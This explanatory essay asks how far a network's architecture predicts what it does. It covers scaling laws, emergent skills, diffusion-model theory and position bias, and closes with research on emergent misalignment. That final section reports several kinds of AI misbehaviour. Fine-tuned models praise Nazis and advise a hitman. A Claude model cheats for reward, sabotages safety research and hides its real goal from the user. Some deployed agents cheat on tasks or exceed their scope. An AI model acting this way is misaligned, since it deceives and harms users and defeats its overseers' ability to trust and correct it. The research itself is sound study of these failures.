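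These experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the team extrapolated to estimate the effect on large ones. The experiments also used an LSTM without later improvements. But the result suggests that architecture can change how fast a model improves with computation. Merrill and colleagues did not find this when they compared transformers with hybrids.

### Sutton's argument

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in. He gave examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where systems that researchers had worked hard to build around such knowledge lost to systems that relied on large amounts of search or learning.

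The comparisons above fit this argument but don't test it directly, because the transformers, LSTMs and hybrids were all general learners, with no rules of grammar or facts about the world built in. Sutton would expect a method that makes better use of computation to gain a growing advantage, as the transformer did over the LSTM.

The results count against the stronger claim that architecture doesn't matter. Reaching the harder target loss with LSTMs would have taken 29 times the computation. The advantage over LSTMs was much smaller with less computation, so tests on only very small models would have underestimated it. A better architecture seems to help more when more computation is available.

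### Skills that don't follow the loss

A model with lower loss is usually more capable, but not on every task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 (39%). On others it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly or showed no trend. Measuring the loss on a different text could change which training data looked better. Some tasks also behaved differently in two studies, such as a test of common sense on which scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another.

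Some of this unpredictability comes from chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained hundreds of copies that differed only in the random seed. At many sizes, the copies split into one group that could do the longer sums and another that mostly couldn't. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size might have seen a sudden jump in performance.

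They found a similar split in a real language model. They replaced the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5, in its version with 0.5 billion parameters, with random weights and trained it further on a mixture of exam questions and news, repeating this 80 times. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near 0% on MMLU because they hadn't learned to answer in the right format. Others scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. All the copies of a model three times larger scored around 25% or more. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning a format than about learning the subjects in the exam.

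Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a model when a skill appears. They studied ten training runs of the Pythia model at each of five sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, and others learned it at very different times. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

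The skill appeared abruptly, when several attention heads (parts of the model that compute attention separately) learned which parts of the input to attend to. When the team copied these attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the skill appeared, that produced most of the improvement. Researchers can therefore sometimes explain why a skill appeared, even though they couldn't have predicted when it would.

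A language model's average performance can be predictable even if its individual skills are not. Merrill and colleagues build on a theory that a language model learns many separate skills, each of which lowers the loss a little. Suppose a model has an even chance of learning each of 10,000 skills, independently of the others. It will almost certainly learn between 4,800 and 5,200 of them, so a forecast of its average performance will be accurate even though a forecast about any one skill has only a 50% chance of being right.

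Better methods may reduce the problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to predict the accuracy of language models on 66 tasks. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula, and it also worked for types of model it wasn't trained on. But it requires a record of how a model's accuracy has changed so far in training, so it can't replace a forecast made from the design before training starts.

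### Asking language models to predict training

*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct test of whether anyone can predict the results of training from a description of the network. Each of its 500 questions describes a small artificial dataset and three ways to train a network on it, including the full code. The task is to pick the one that will give the best result. The team found the answers by running all three with ten random seeds, and kept only questions where one was clearly best.

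The best language models answered about 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing. Ten machine learning researchers answered 50 of the questions each. They averaged 51%, and the best scored 66%.

The models did much worse when only the architecture varied. The leading ones were right on 85–87% of the questions where the options differed only in the optimizer (the method for adjusting the weights) and its settings, but on 58–61% of those where only the architecture differed. GPT-6 Astra was right on 38% of the architecture questions. The best human score on these was 65%, but this is weak evidence that people are better at them, because it is the highest of ten people's scores and, if a third of the 50 questions were about architecture, it comes from only about 17 answers.

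The models' predictions also depended too little on the dataset. The team made pairs of questions with the same three options but different datasets. The models were right 81–95% of the time when the same option won on both datasets, but only 46–50% of the time when the winner changed. Giving them more time to reason made little difference. The team used the same questions to develop a decision rule based mainly on the effective learning rate. It scored 78%, slightly above the best language models.

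The networks were tiny, so the results may not apply to large language models. The test was also easier than real forecasting in one way, because the team had removed any question where the random seed could change the winner. Even so, neither people nor language models could reliably tell which architecture would do best, though they were given every detail of the design and the data.

### What language models can do without a copied brain

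Language models have become broadly capable without anyone copying a brain. The clearest examples are in mathematics. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. In December, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, a model built by Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

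In the December 2026 LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Progress is also fast across a wider range of tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch had estimated in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate a five-point gain would take about four months. The index is useful for tracking progress, but its trend comes from past scores and doesn't show which changes in design, data or computation produced them.

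Supporters of brain-inspired projects can reply that language models did copy something from people, since their training text contains facts, arguments and methods that humans worked out over centuries. If Byrnes is right that language models mostly imitate human text, their success shows that an architecture very different from the brain's can absorb human knowledge, but not that it could have discovered that knowledge without us.

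OpenAI's report on GPT-4 found that the model's exam results came mainly from its first stage of training, in which it learned to predict text. Later training on human feedback made no difference, on average, to its scores on multiple-choice questions.

The new proofs make the strongest version of this view hard to defend, because no model could have copied a proof that nobody had written. A weaker version is still plausible, in which the models learned mathematical methods from people and combined them in new ways, making far more attempts than any person could. There is also a dispute over how much of the Navier–Stokes proof was new. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

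A cleaner test would be to train a language model without any human text and see whether it develops comparable abilities. Until someone does that, language models are strong evidence that people can build broadly capable AI without copying a brain, but much weaker evidence that they could do so without the knowledge that brains have produced. Building a language model takes a lot of text and computation but hardly any neuroscience. Developers can forecast a model's loss before training it, but they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do, and a little fine-tuning after those tests can change how it behaves.

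## Image generators: pictures predicted from two properties of the network

For some small image generators, researchers can predict most of a particular picture, pixel by pixel, whereas forecasts of a language model's average error don't predict what the model will write. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) derives a formula for predicting the pictures from two properties of the network's architecture. The formula also needs the training images and a fitted scale, and it is less accurate when the network includes attention.

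### From noise to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. Their builders add random noise to the training images, in amounts ranging from a trace to almost pure noise, and train a network to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the clean image, and the program moves the noisy one a little towards that estimate.

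If x is a clean image written as a list of pixel values, its noisy version is

y = ax + sz

where z is random noise and a² + s² = 1. When generation starts, a is almost 0, and when it ends, s is almost 0.

The loss is the squared difference between the network's estimate and the clean image. The estimate that makes this loss as small as possible is a weighted average of the training images, which anyone can calculate without training a network. The weight of training image xᵢ is proportional to

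exp(−‖y − axᵢ‖² / 2s²)

where ‖y − axᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between pixels. The training images most like the noisy picture therefore count most. Moving the picture towards its best match makes the match closer, which increases that image's weight. As the noise falls, s shrinks and the weights become more unequal, until one training image has nearly all the weight and the picture becomes a copy of it.

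A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training images. Real diffusion models make new pictures, so something must stop them from learning the perfect solution. Kamb and Ganguli looked for the cause in the architecture.

### Locality and equivariance

They studied convolutional networks, whose small, repeated filters give them two properties. Locality means the estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch of the picture around it. Translation equivariance means shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it is.

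Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate a network could make with each property. With equivariance alone, the weighted average includes every training image in every shifted position, so the network could make only shifted copies of those images.

With locality alone, each pixel has its own set of weights, proportional to

exp(−‖y_P − ax_{i,P}‖² / 2s²)

where P means that only the pixels in the surrounding patch count. Distant pixels can now settle on different training images. For example, the left side of a face might come from one photograph and the right side from another, but each piece has to stay where it was in the original.

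With both properties, the formula compares the patch around each pixel with every same-sized patch anywhere in the training images, and takes a weighted average of the training patches' central pixels. The finished picture is a mosaic in which each pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

Most convolutional networks surround the picture with zeros, so their output near the border can depend on a pixel's position. Kamb and Ganguli's formula accounts for this by comparing corner patches only with corner patches, and edge patches only with similar edge patches.

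### One black image and one white

Suppose there are only two training images, one all black (every pixel is −1) and one all white (every pixel is 1). Ambrogioni (2026), in *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*, shows that the best estimate for a pixel is then

tanh(aS / s²)

where S is the sum of the pixels that the network can use, and tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1.

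If the network uses the whole picture, S is the same for every pixel, so the picture ends up all black or all white. If it uses 3×3 patches, each pixel has its own S. Suppose a is 0.6 and s² is 0.64. If the nine pixels in a patch add up to 2, the estimate for the central pixel is 0.95, which is nearly white. If they add up to −2, it is −0.95, which is nearly black. So one part of the picture can turn white while another turns black.

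When the process ends, every pixel is black or white and matches the majority of its 3×3 patch. A single white pixel can't remain on a black background, but vertical stripes at least two pixels wide can, because at least six of the nine pixels in each patch have the same colour as the central one. With only two training images, this rule allows 4,870,846 patterns on a 32×32 picture whose opposite edges join, counting only vertical stripes.

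### Testing the formula

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, ResNets and U-Nets, on four sets of small images. They gave each network and the formula the same 100 random noise images and compared the finished pictures. They measured the match with r², the share of the variation between pixels in the network's picture that the formula accounts for.

The table gives the median r² for the better version of the formula in each case, and for a perfect learner, which can only copy its training images.

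| Training images | ResNet: formula | ResNet: perfect learner | U-Net: formula | U-Net: perfect learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The formula reproduces some of the networks' mistakes. The networks sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula did the same when it started from the same noise. Late in the process, each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, which is too small to show how many legs the trousers already have.

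The fitted scale is the width of the patch, which shrinks from a large part of the picture to 3×3 pixels as the noise falls. Kamb and Ganguli couldn't predict the widths in advance, so at each step they chose the width that brought the formula's output closest to a trained network's. Fitting alone can't explain the match, because the same 20 or so widths had to work for 100 different pictures, each with hundreds or thousands of pixel values.

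The researchers also had to choose between versions of the formula. For the U-Net trained on faces, the version without equivariance predicted its images better, with an r² of 0.90 instead of 0.85. A U-Net can use the whole picture to determine a pixel's position, which helps with faces because eyes and mouths are always in similar places. But the U-Nets trained on other images could have done this too and apparently didn't, so the architecture alone would not have shown which version to use.

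Many image generators also have attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect each other directly. Kamb and Ganguli tested their formula on an existing U-Net with attention, reusing the patch widths they had fitted to a ResNet. The median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a perfect learner. The network often seemed to turn the formula's patchwork into a recognisable object on a smoother background, which the theory doesn't explain.

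### Does locality come from the images?

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that networks learn locality from their training images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so a network that removes noise well will rely mostly on nearby pixels, whatever its architecture. Transformers have no built-in locality, but when the team trained a transformer and a U-Net on CIFAR10, both relied on similar areas around each pixel. In a network trained on centred faces, the areas followed the layout of the face, linking one eye with the other.

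The team also changed the images while keeping the network the same. They added a faint letter W in a random colour to each CIFAR10 image and trained a new U-Net. At low noise levels, the network relied on pixels in the shape of a W, including ones far apart.

To predict which pixels matter, they used the Wiener filter, the best way to remove noise using only multiplication and addition. It breaks a picture into patterns and multiplies the strength of each one by

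v / (v + s²)

where v is how much the training images vary along that pattern. If a pattern varies four times as much as the noise, the filter keeps 80% of it, and if it varies a quarter as much, the filter keeps 20%. Lukoianov and colleagues used the filter to select the pixels that matter for each estimate, and put these into Kamb and Ganguli's formula in place of the square patches. They also dropped equivariance, which hadn't helped. They then compared the formulas with trained U-Nets, using the average r²:

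| Training images | Kamb and Ganguli | Wiener filter alone | Lukoianov and colleagues | A second trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Animal faces (AFHQv2) | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| MNIST | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula did much worse in this test than in their own, but the two tests differed. Kamb and Ganguli ran their networks for 150 steps and left out normalisation layers, which might have carried information across the whole picture. Lukoianov and colleagues used other U-Nets, ran them for 10 steps and wrote their own version of the formula. The high scores in Kamb and Ganguli's test may therefore apply only to a narrow class of networks.

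The last column compares two networks with the same architecture and training images but different random starting weights. They produced very similar pictures, so the architecture, images and training method determine most of the result. A better formula could therefore, in principle, predict more of it.

The rival formula also uses a cutoff that the theory doesn't determine. Lukoianov and colleagues ignored any pixel whose influence was below 2% of the largest. In a separate comparison, raising this cutoff to 5% increased r² on CIFAR10 from 0.67 to 0.77 but reduced it on FashionMNIST from 0.41 to 0.07.

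Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, instead kept the images the same and changed the network. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces and had each generate images from the same noise. Pooling layers shrink the picture so that later layers can take in more of it at once. The standard version had three of them and produced fairly realistic new faces. With four, the network mostly copied its training images, and with two it produced distorted faces. Giving the standard version fewer filters made its pictures blurry, even though it could still use the same area around each pixel.

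They also trained networks with no built-in locality. The one with 1,000 units in its hidden layers copied the 1,000 training images, but versions with 500 and 100 units made new pictures. Limiting the number of hidden units can therefore also prevent copying.

Both the images and the architecture matter, since changing either changed what the networks did. Lukoianov and colleagues seem to be right that the images largely determine which pixels a flexible network relies on. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also notes that models built in different ways tend to produce similar pictures if they train on the same data. But the architecture limits what a network can learn from its images. Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet could use only a 17×17 area at each step, so no images could have taught it to link pixels farther apart in a single step.

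Both formulas average the training images, giving more weight to those that better match part of the noisy picture. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) brings such formulas into one framework. Predicting a picture with either formula requires the training images as well as the architecture, because a network trained on shoes will draw shoes.

### Extensions to discrete data and to the spread of information

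Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, extended Kamb and Ganguli's theory to discrete data, in which each position holds one of a limited set of symbols, as in text. They tested it on images with two, four or eight possible values per pixel. Here, adding noise means replacing some values at random. A training patch has a weight proportional to

e^(−βd)

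where d is the number of positions at which it differs from the noisy patch. The amount of noise and the number of possible values determine β, so nobody has to fit it. For example, with two values and a 50% chance that noise leaves a pixel alone, β is ln 3, and each extra mismatch divides a patch's weight by three.

On CIFAR10 with each pixel limited to eight values, the formula and a trained network gave the same most likely value for 92% of pixels when the patches were 3×3, but only 82% when they were 7×7. There are about 134 million possible 3×3 patches and about 10⁴⁴ possible 7×7 patches, so 5,000 training images contain hardly any of the possible 7×7 patches.

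The theory did less well on masked diffusion, which hides values instead of replacing them. In this case, the ideal formula uses only training patches that match all the visible values exactly. If no patches match, it gives no estimate, though real networks can still produce one. Bechara and colleagues made the predictions much more accurate for larger patches by allowing partial matches, but they had to fit β to the trained networks.

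Neogi and Iqbal (2026) tried to predict how a picture forms without comparing every patch. In *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, they used locality and equivariance to derive a simple equation for the early stages, when the picture is still mostly noise. It implies that information spreads between pixels much as a drop of ink spreads through still water. For information to spread twice as far, a², the measure of progress, must quadruple. Shared information grew in this way in a simple black-and-white example and in a network trained on MNIST. The equation describes only general behaviour, so it can't predict which digit will appear.

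Ambrogioni studied when structure first appears. While there is a lot of noise, an even grey picture is stable, because any lighter or darker areas fade. Below a critical noise level, large light and dark areas start to grow. In the example with one black and one white image, Ambrogioni's formula for 3×3 patches predicts this change when noise still makes up about 94% of the variation, if random fluctuations are ignored. Trained networks, including large ones trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, showed signs of a similar change. Steering a network towards a requested type of object worked better at this stage than at random times.

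### Why transformers neglect the middle of a text

Language models often make better use of information at the beginning or end of a long text than in the middle. Researchers have traced part of this to the transformer's architecture, without using any training data.

Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token take information only from itself and earlier tokens. Before training, attention is spread roughly evenly over the tokens that the mask allows. In a text of three tokens, the last one takes about a third of its information from each. But after one layer, tokens 2 and 3 contain information from token 1, so token 1 has more influence in the next layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that this bias towards the start grows with each layer, whatever the text is about.

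With the mask alone, the end of the text would have the least influence. But transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so the last token keeps some of its own information. The table shows how much each token influences the result at the last position, assuming each residual connection keeps half of the old information.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
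|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, mask only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, mask only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, mask and residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The middle token now has the least influence. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derived the same U-shaped pattern for long texts and networks with many layers, and tested it on a 24-layer version of the language model Qwen2 with random weights. Chowdhury measured how much a small change at each of 2,048 positions affected the final result. The ranking of the positions matched the theory with a correlation of 0.99. Some researchers had attributed the middle's weak influence to RoPE, a common way of encoding each token's position, but removing it made almost no difference to the untrained network.

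The trained model still had the U shape, but training had added sharp peaks. When Chowdhury joined unrelated excerpts of 300 tokens each, the peaks appeared where one excerpt ended and the next began. The architecture therefore predicted the overall shape but not the peaks.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) tested a similar account on 30 combinations of trained model and dataset. Its predictions were about 85% closer to the measured influence than those of simpler versions that ignored residual connections or gave them a fixed strength. Chowdhury points out that the theory takes the strength of the residual connections from trained models, so it doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of training.

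A token's influence also differs from the model's ability to find and use a fact. Chowdhury doesn't claim the bias is impossible to overcome, and describes earlier work by Hsieh and colleagues in which correcting for it significantly improved models' use of the middle of their input.

### The distance to a general intelligence

Kamb and Ganguli's formula predicts individual outputs, which a scaling law does not, but only for a system with a very narrow task. Researchers can write down the perfect solution to that task, then work out how the architecture prevents the network from reaching it. The formula matches the pictures less well when the network has attention, which transformers rely on. Bechara and colleagues leave attention-based models to future work.

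Predicting a system's output can also take longer than running the system. In Lukoianov and colleagues' rough timings, Kamb and Ganguli's formula took nearly 80 times as long as a trained network to generate a CIFAR10 picture. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining a picture, such as one of trousers with three legs, than for quickly predicting the network's output.

The theory of position bias covers the architecture behind today's most capable models, but it predicts only a general tendency. A lawyer could learn from it that a model may overlook a clause in the middle of a long contract, but not which clause the model will miss or what it will advise. An AGI would also act over long periods, and its actions would change what it observes next. None of these theories covers such a system or predicts what goals it would pursue.

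## One architecture, different conduct: language models after a small fine-tuning

A language model's architecture does not by itself determine what the model pursues, because a little extra training on one narrow task can change how it behaves elsewhere while leaving the architecture the same. In 2025 a group of AI safety researchers found this when they fine-tuned a helpful chatbot, which means they trained it a little further on a small, specific set of examples. The examples contained only flawed computer code, but the chatbot began to recommend crimes and praise Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

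### Six thousand pieces of flawed code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In each example, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant replies with insecure code without mentioning the flaw. For example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant writes one that also lets everyone on the computer change the copy.

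The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, as expected. The team also asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user was fed up with their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. When asked for its thoughts about AI, it wrote that AI should enslave humans.

A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and the team counted answers scoring below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The team had selected the questions, so the 20% is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. But the original model answered the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

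### The same code, requested for a class

To find out what in the examples caused this, the team fine-tuned other models on altered data.

| Fine-tuning data | What the user asks for | What the assistant provides | Broad misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary code | Code with an undisclosed flaw | Yes, in 20% of answers |
| Secure code | The same ordinary code | Code without the flaw | No similar effect |
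| Insecure code on request | Code with a flaw, for example for teaching | The same flawed code | No similar effect |
| Jailbreak | Something harmful | What the user asked for | No similar effect |

The secure and insecure datasets contain the same requests and differ only in the answers, so the effect depends on the flaws in the code. However, a model trained on the same flawed code did not become broadly misaligned when the users in its training data explained that the code was for a computer security class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as what it writes. The assistant is deceiving a beginner if it hides a flaw in their program, but it is helping a student who asked for an example of one.

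The project's supervisor, Owain Evans, is a little more cautious about the result in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. He says the request for insecure code removes the misalignment "for the most part", and that some can remain under particular conditions.

The jailbreak models complied with harmful requests but did not volunteer harmful advice. The insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests, but gave harmful answers to innocent questions. The two kinds of behaviour may sometimes occur together. Evans describes models that Anthropic had trained to answer every request so that it could test how dangerous they might be. They turned out to have some malicious tendencies that Anthropic hadn't intended.

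Apparent intent is probably only part of the explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers people had posted to chemistry questions online. The most downvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned. The most upvoted answers, in which it is hard to see malice, did the same to a lesser degree. Any further training may undo some of a model's earlier safety training.

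Lost safety training can't explain everything either, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained to be safe or to act as an assistant. After training on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while a copy trained on secure code did not. The exact rate is uncertain because the base models answered everything with code and the team had to put its questions inside a programming task. A line of code that displays "join my cult", for example, could count as either insecure code or a misaligned answer.

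### What researchers expected

Evans told 80,000 Hours that the team ran a small survey asking people to predict the result, without telling them it was surprising. Knowing that could have led them to guess that the obvious answer was wrong. The people surveyed did not expect what the team had found.

A small survey is weak evidence by itself, but the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* also states that the team knew of no one who had predicted this type of behaviour. Evans knows of no earlier theory that implied it. Researchers did not predict the result even though they already knew how transformers work and the fine-tuning data can be described in a sentence.

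### Other models and other data

Other teams have since produced the effect in many models. Betley and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Those models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Other researchers found the effect in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

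More capable models usually show this misalignment more strongly. Training on insecure code had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini, but it produced misaligned answers about 20% of the time in GPT-4o and 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. Turner and colleagues also found that the rate of misaligned answers rose with model size, except in the Gemma family. Evans suggests that a weak model may not understand what is wrong with the code. It would have to recognise the flaw, notice that the user hadn't asked for it, and work out that the user might be fooled. Some of the weaker models did become misaligned after training on other kinds of bad behaviour, which fits this explanation if the harm in those examples was easier to recognise.

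The training examples don't need to contain harmful advice or code. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 of these lists, many of which contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The resulting models gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training examples. Fine-tuning on lists that GPT-4o had written without the evil instruction had almost no effect.

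Similar changes can happen without any malice. Evans's group fine-tuned a model on about 200 bird names that people used in the 19th century but rarely use now. It began to answer as if it were living in that century, and named the electric telegraph as a recent invention. The same training had this effect on some language models but not others, and the group doesn't yet know why.

### A change of character

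One explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from all over the internet. To do this well, it has to imitate many kinds of writer, including cruel and dishonest ones. Later training teaches it to write as one character, the helpful assistant, but it can still write as the others. Evans thinks fine-tuning on insecure code changes the assistant's character by reusing traits the model learned from imitating those other writers.

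At least two characters would write the 6,000 flawed programs. One is malicious only in code, and the other is malicious in general. The examples fit both, just as (0,0) and (1,1) fit both an AND unit and an OR unit. Evans argues that the generally malicious character is more likely because human writing contains many people like that and hardly any who are good except when programming. In a talk on *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans also suggested that the training rewards malice in code while nothing pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that models reach the broad solution more easily than the narrow one.

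Researchers have found patterns inside models that fit this account. In one method, they have a model write pairs of answers, one evil and one not, and measure how its internal activity differs between the two. Adding this difference to the model's activity makes its answers more evil, and subtracting it makes them less so. Betley and colleagues report that this kind of adjustment can raise or lower emergent misalignment. They also report that an OpenAI team found a "toxic persona" feature that training on insecure code strengthens, and that then becomes active when users ask about things other than code. OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes wrote that they needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

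These features help explain the change after it has happened, but they don't yet provide a reliable warning. Evans told 80,000 Hours that methods that look only inside a network are still poor at determining whether it is misaligned.

### Predicting the next case

Emergent misalignment has appeared so often that researchers can now expect it in new cases. If a developer fine-tunes a capable language model on examples of undisclosed harm, some of its other behaviour will probably get worse. Predicting how much worse, or in which conversations, is harder.

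Zhang and colleagues found that the better a model learns the bad examples in its narrow training data, as measured by a lower training loss, the more misaligned its behaviour usually becomes elsewhere. They tried to break this link by varying how the learning rate changed during training, but it generally held. On a set of 320 questions about harmful subjects, no run scored more than about two points out of 100 better than a run with a higher training loss.

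They also recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question before fine-tuning. From this they could predict 20–50% of the variation between questions in how harmful the model's answers would be afterwards. But they had to fit the predictor to the scores of models that were already fine-tuned, so it can help predict which questions will go badly, but a developer can't use it to predict what a new dataset will do. Repeating the same fine-tuning also produces models that differ in how misaligned they are, and a single model may answer the same question well one time and badly the next.

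None of these predictions use much information about architecture. The models are nearly all transformers that learned from similar text, so the replications can't show whether the design or the text causes the effect. Someone could test this by training a transformer and a different kind of network on the same text, then fine-tuning both on insecure code. If both became misaligned to the same degree, the transformer's design would probably not be the cause.

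Another of Evans's experiments suggests that a model's starting weights matter a lot. His group gave one model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model then chose owls about 60% of the time, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. The preference transferred when both models came from the same base model, but not when one was a GPT model and the other a Llama model. Both are transformers, so a shared general design was not enough for the transfer to work.

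### From harmful answers to cheating

A model that gives nasty advice doesn't necessarily have a goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". An experiment at Anthropic, which Evans recounted to 80,000 Hours, bears more directly on what a model pursues. Anthropic trained a Claude model on programming tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, then became misaligned in other ways. When researchers used it to help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. When asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then wrote to the user that its goal was to be helpful.

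Cheating also varies widely between models that companies have released. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, published the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

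| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from the same developer can cheat at very different rates. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Claude Opus 5 more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the two Gemini models.

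The table doesn't show whether training causes these differences. Models from one developer probably have similar architectures, but two releases may differ in size, design, pretraining text and later training all at once. Betley and colleagues could identify a cause because they started each time from the same model and changed only the examples.

Test conditions also affect how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Without any fine-tuning, agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

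Testers also have to decide what counts as cheating and how to detect it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. It uses a language model as a monitor to look for cases, and treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. A tester with a different definition or monitor could therefore publish a different rate for the same tested model.

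### If training and data fix the aims

The simplest reading of Betley and colleagues' experiment is that training and data determine what a system pursues. Two models with the same architecture and starting weights behaved very differently because one trained on flawed code and the other on sound code. On this reading, an AGI's builders would learn little about its aims from studying its architecture. They would have to control what it learns from and test it again after every fine-tuning, however small.

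Removing the bad examples from training data is not enough to control what a model learns. Evans's group fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music. The facts identified him only when taken together, so a filter that checked one example at a time would probably have passed all 90. After the fine-tuning, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, which were not in the training data.

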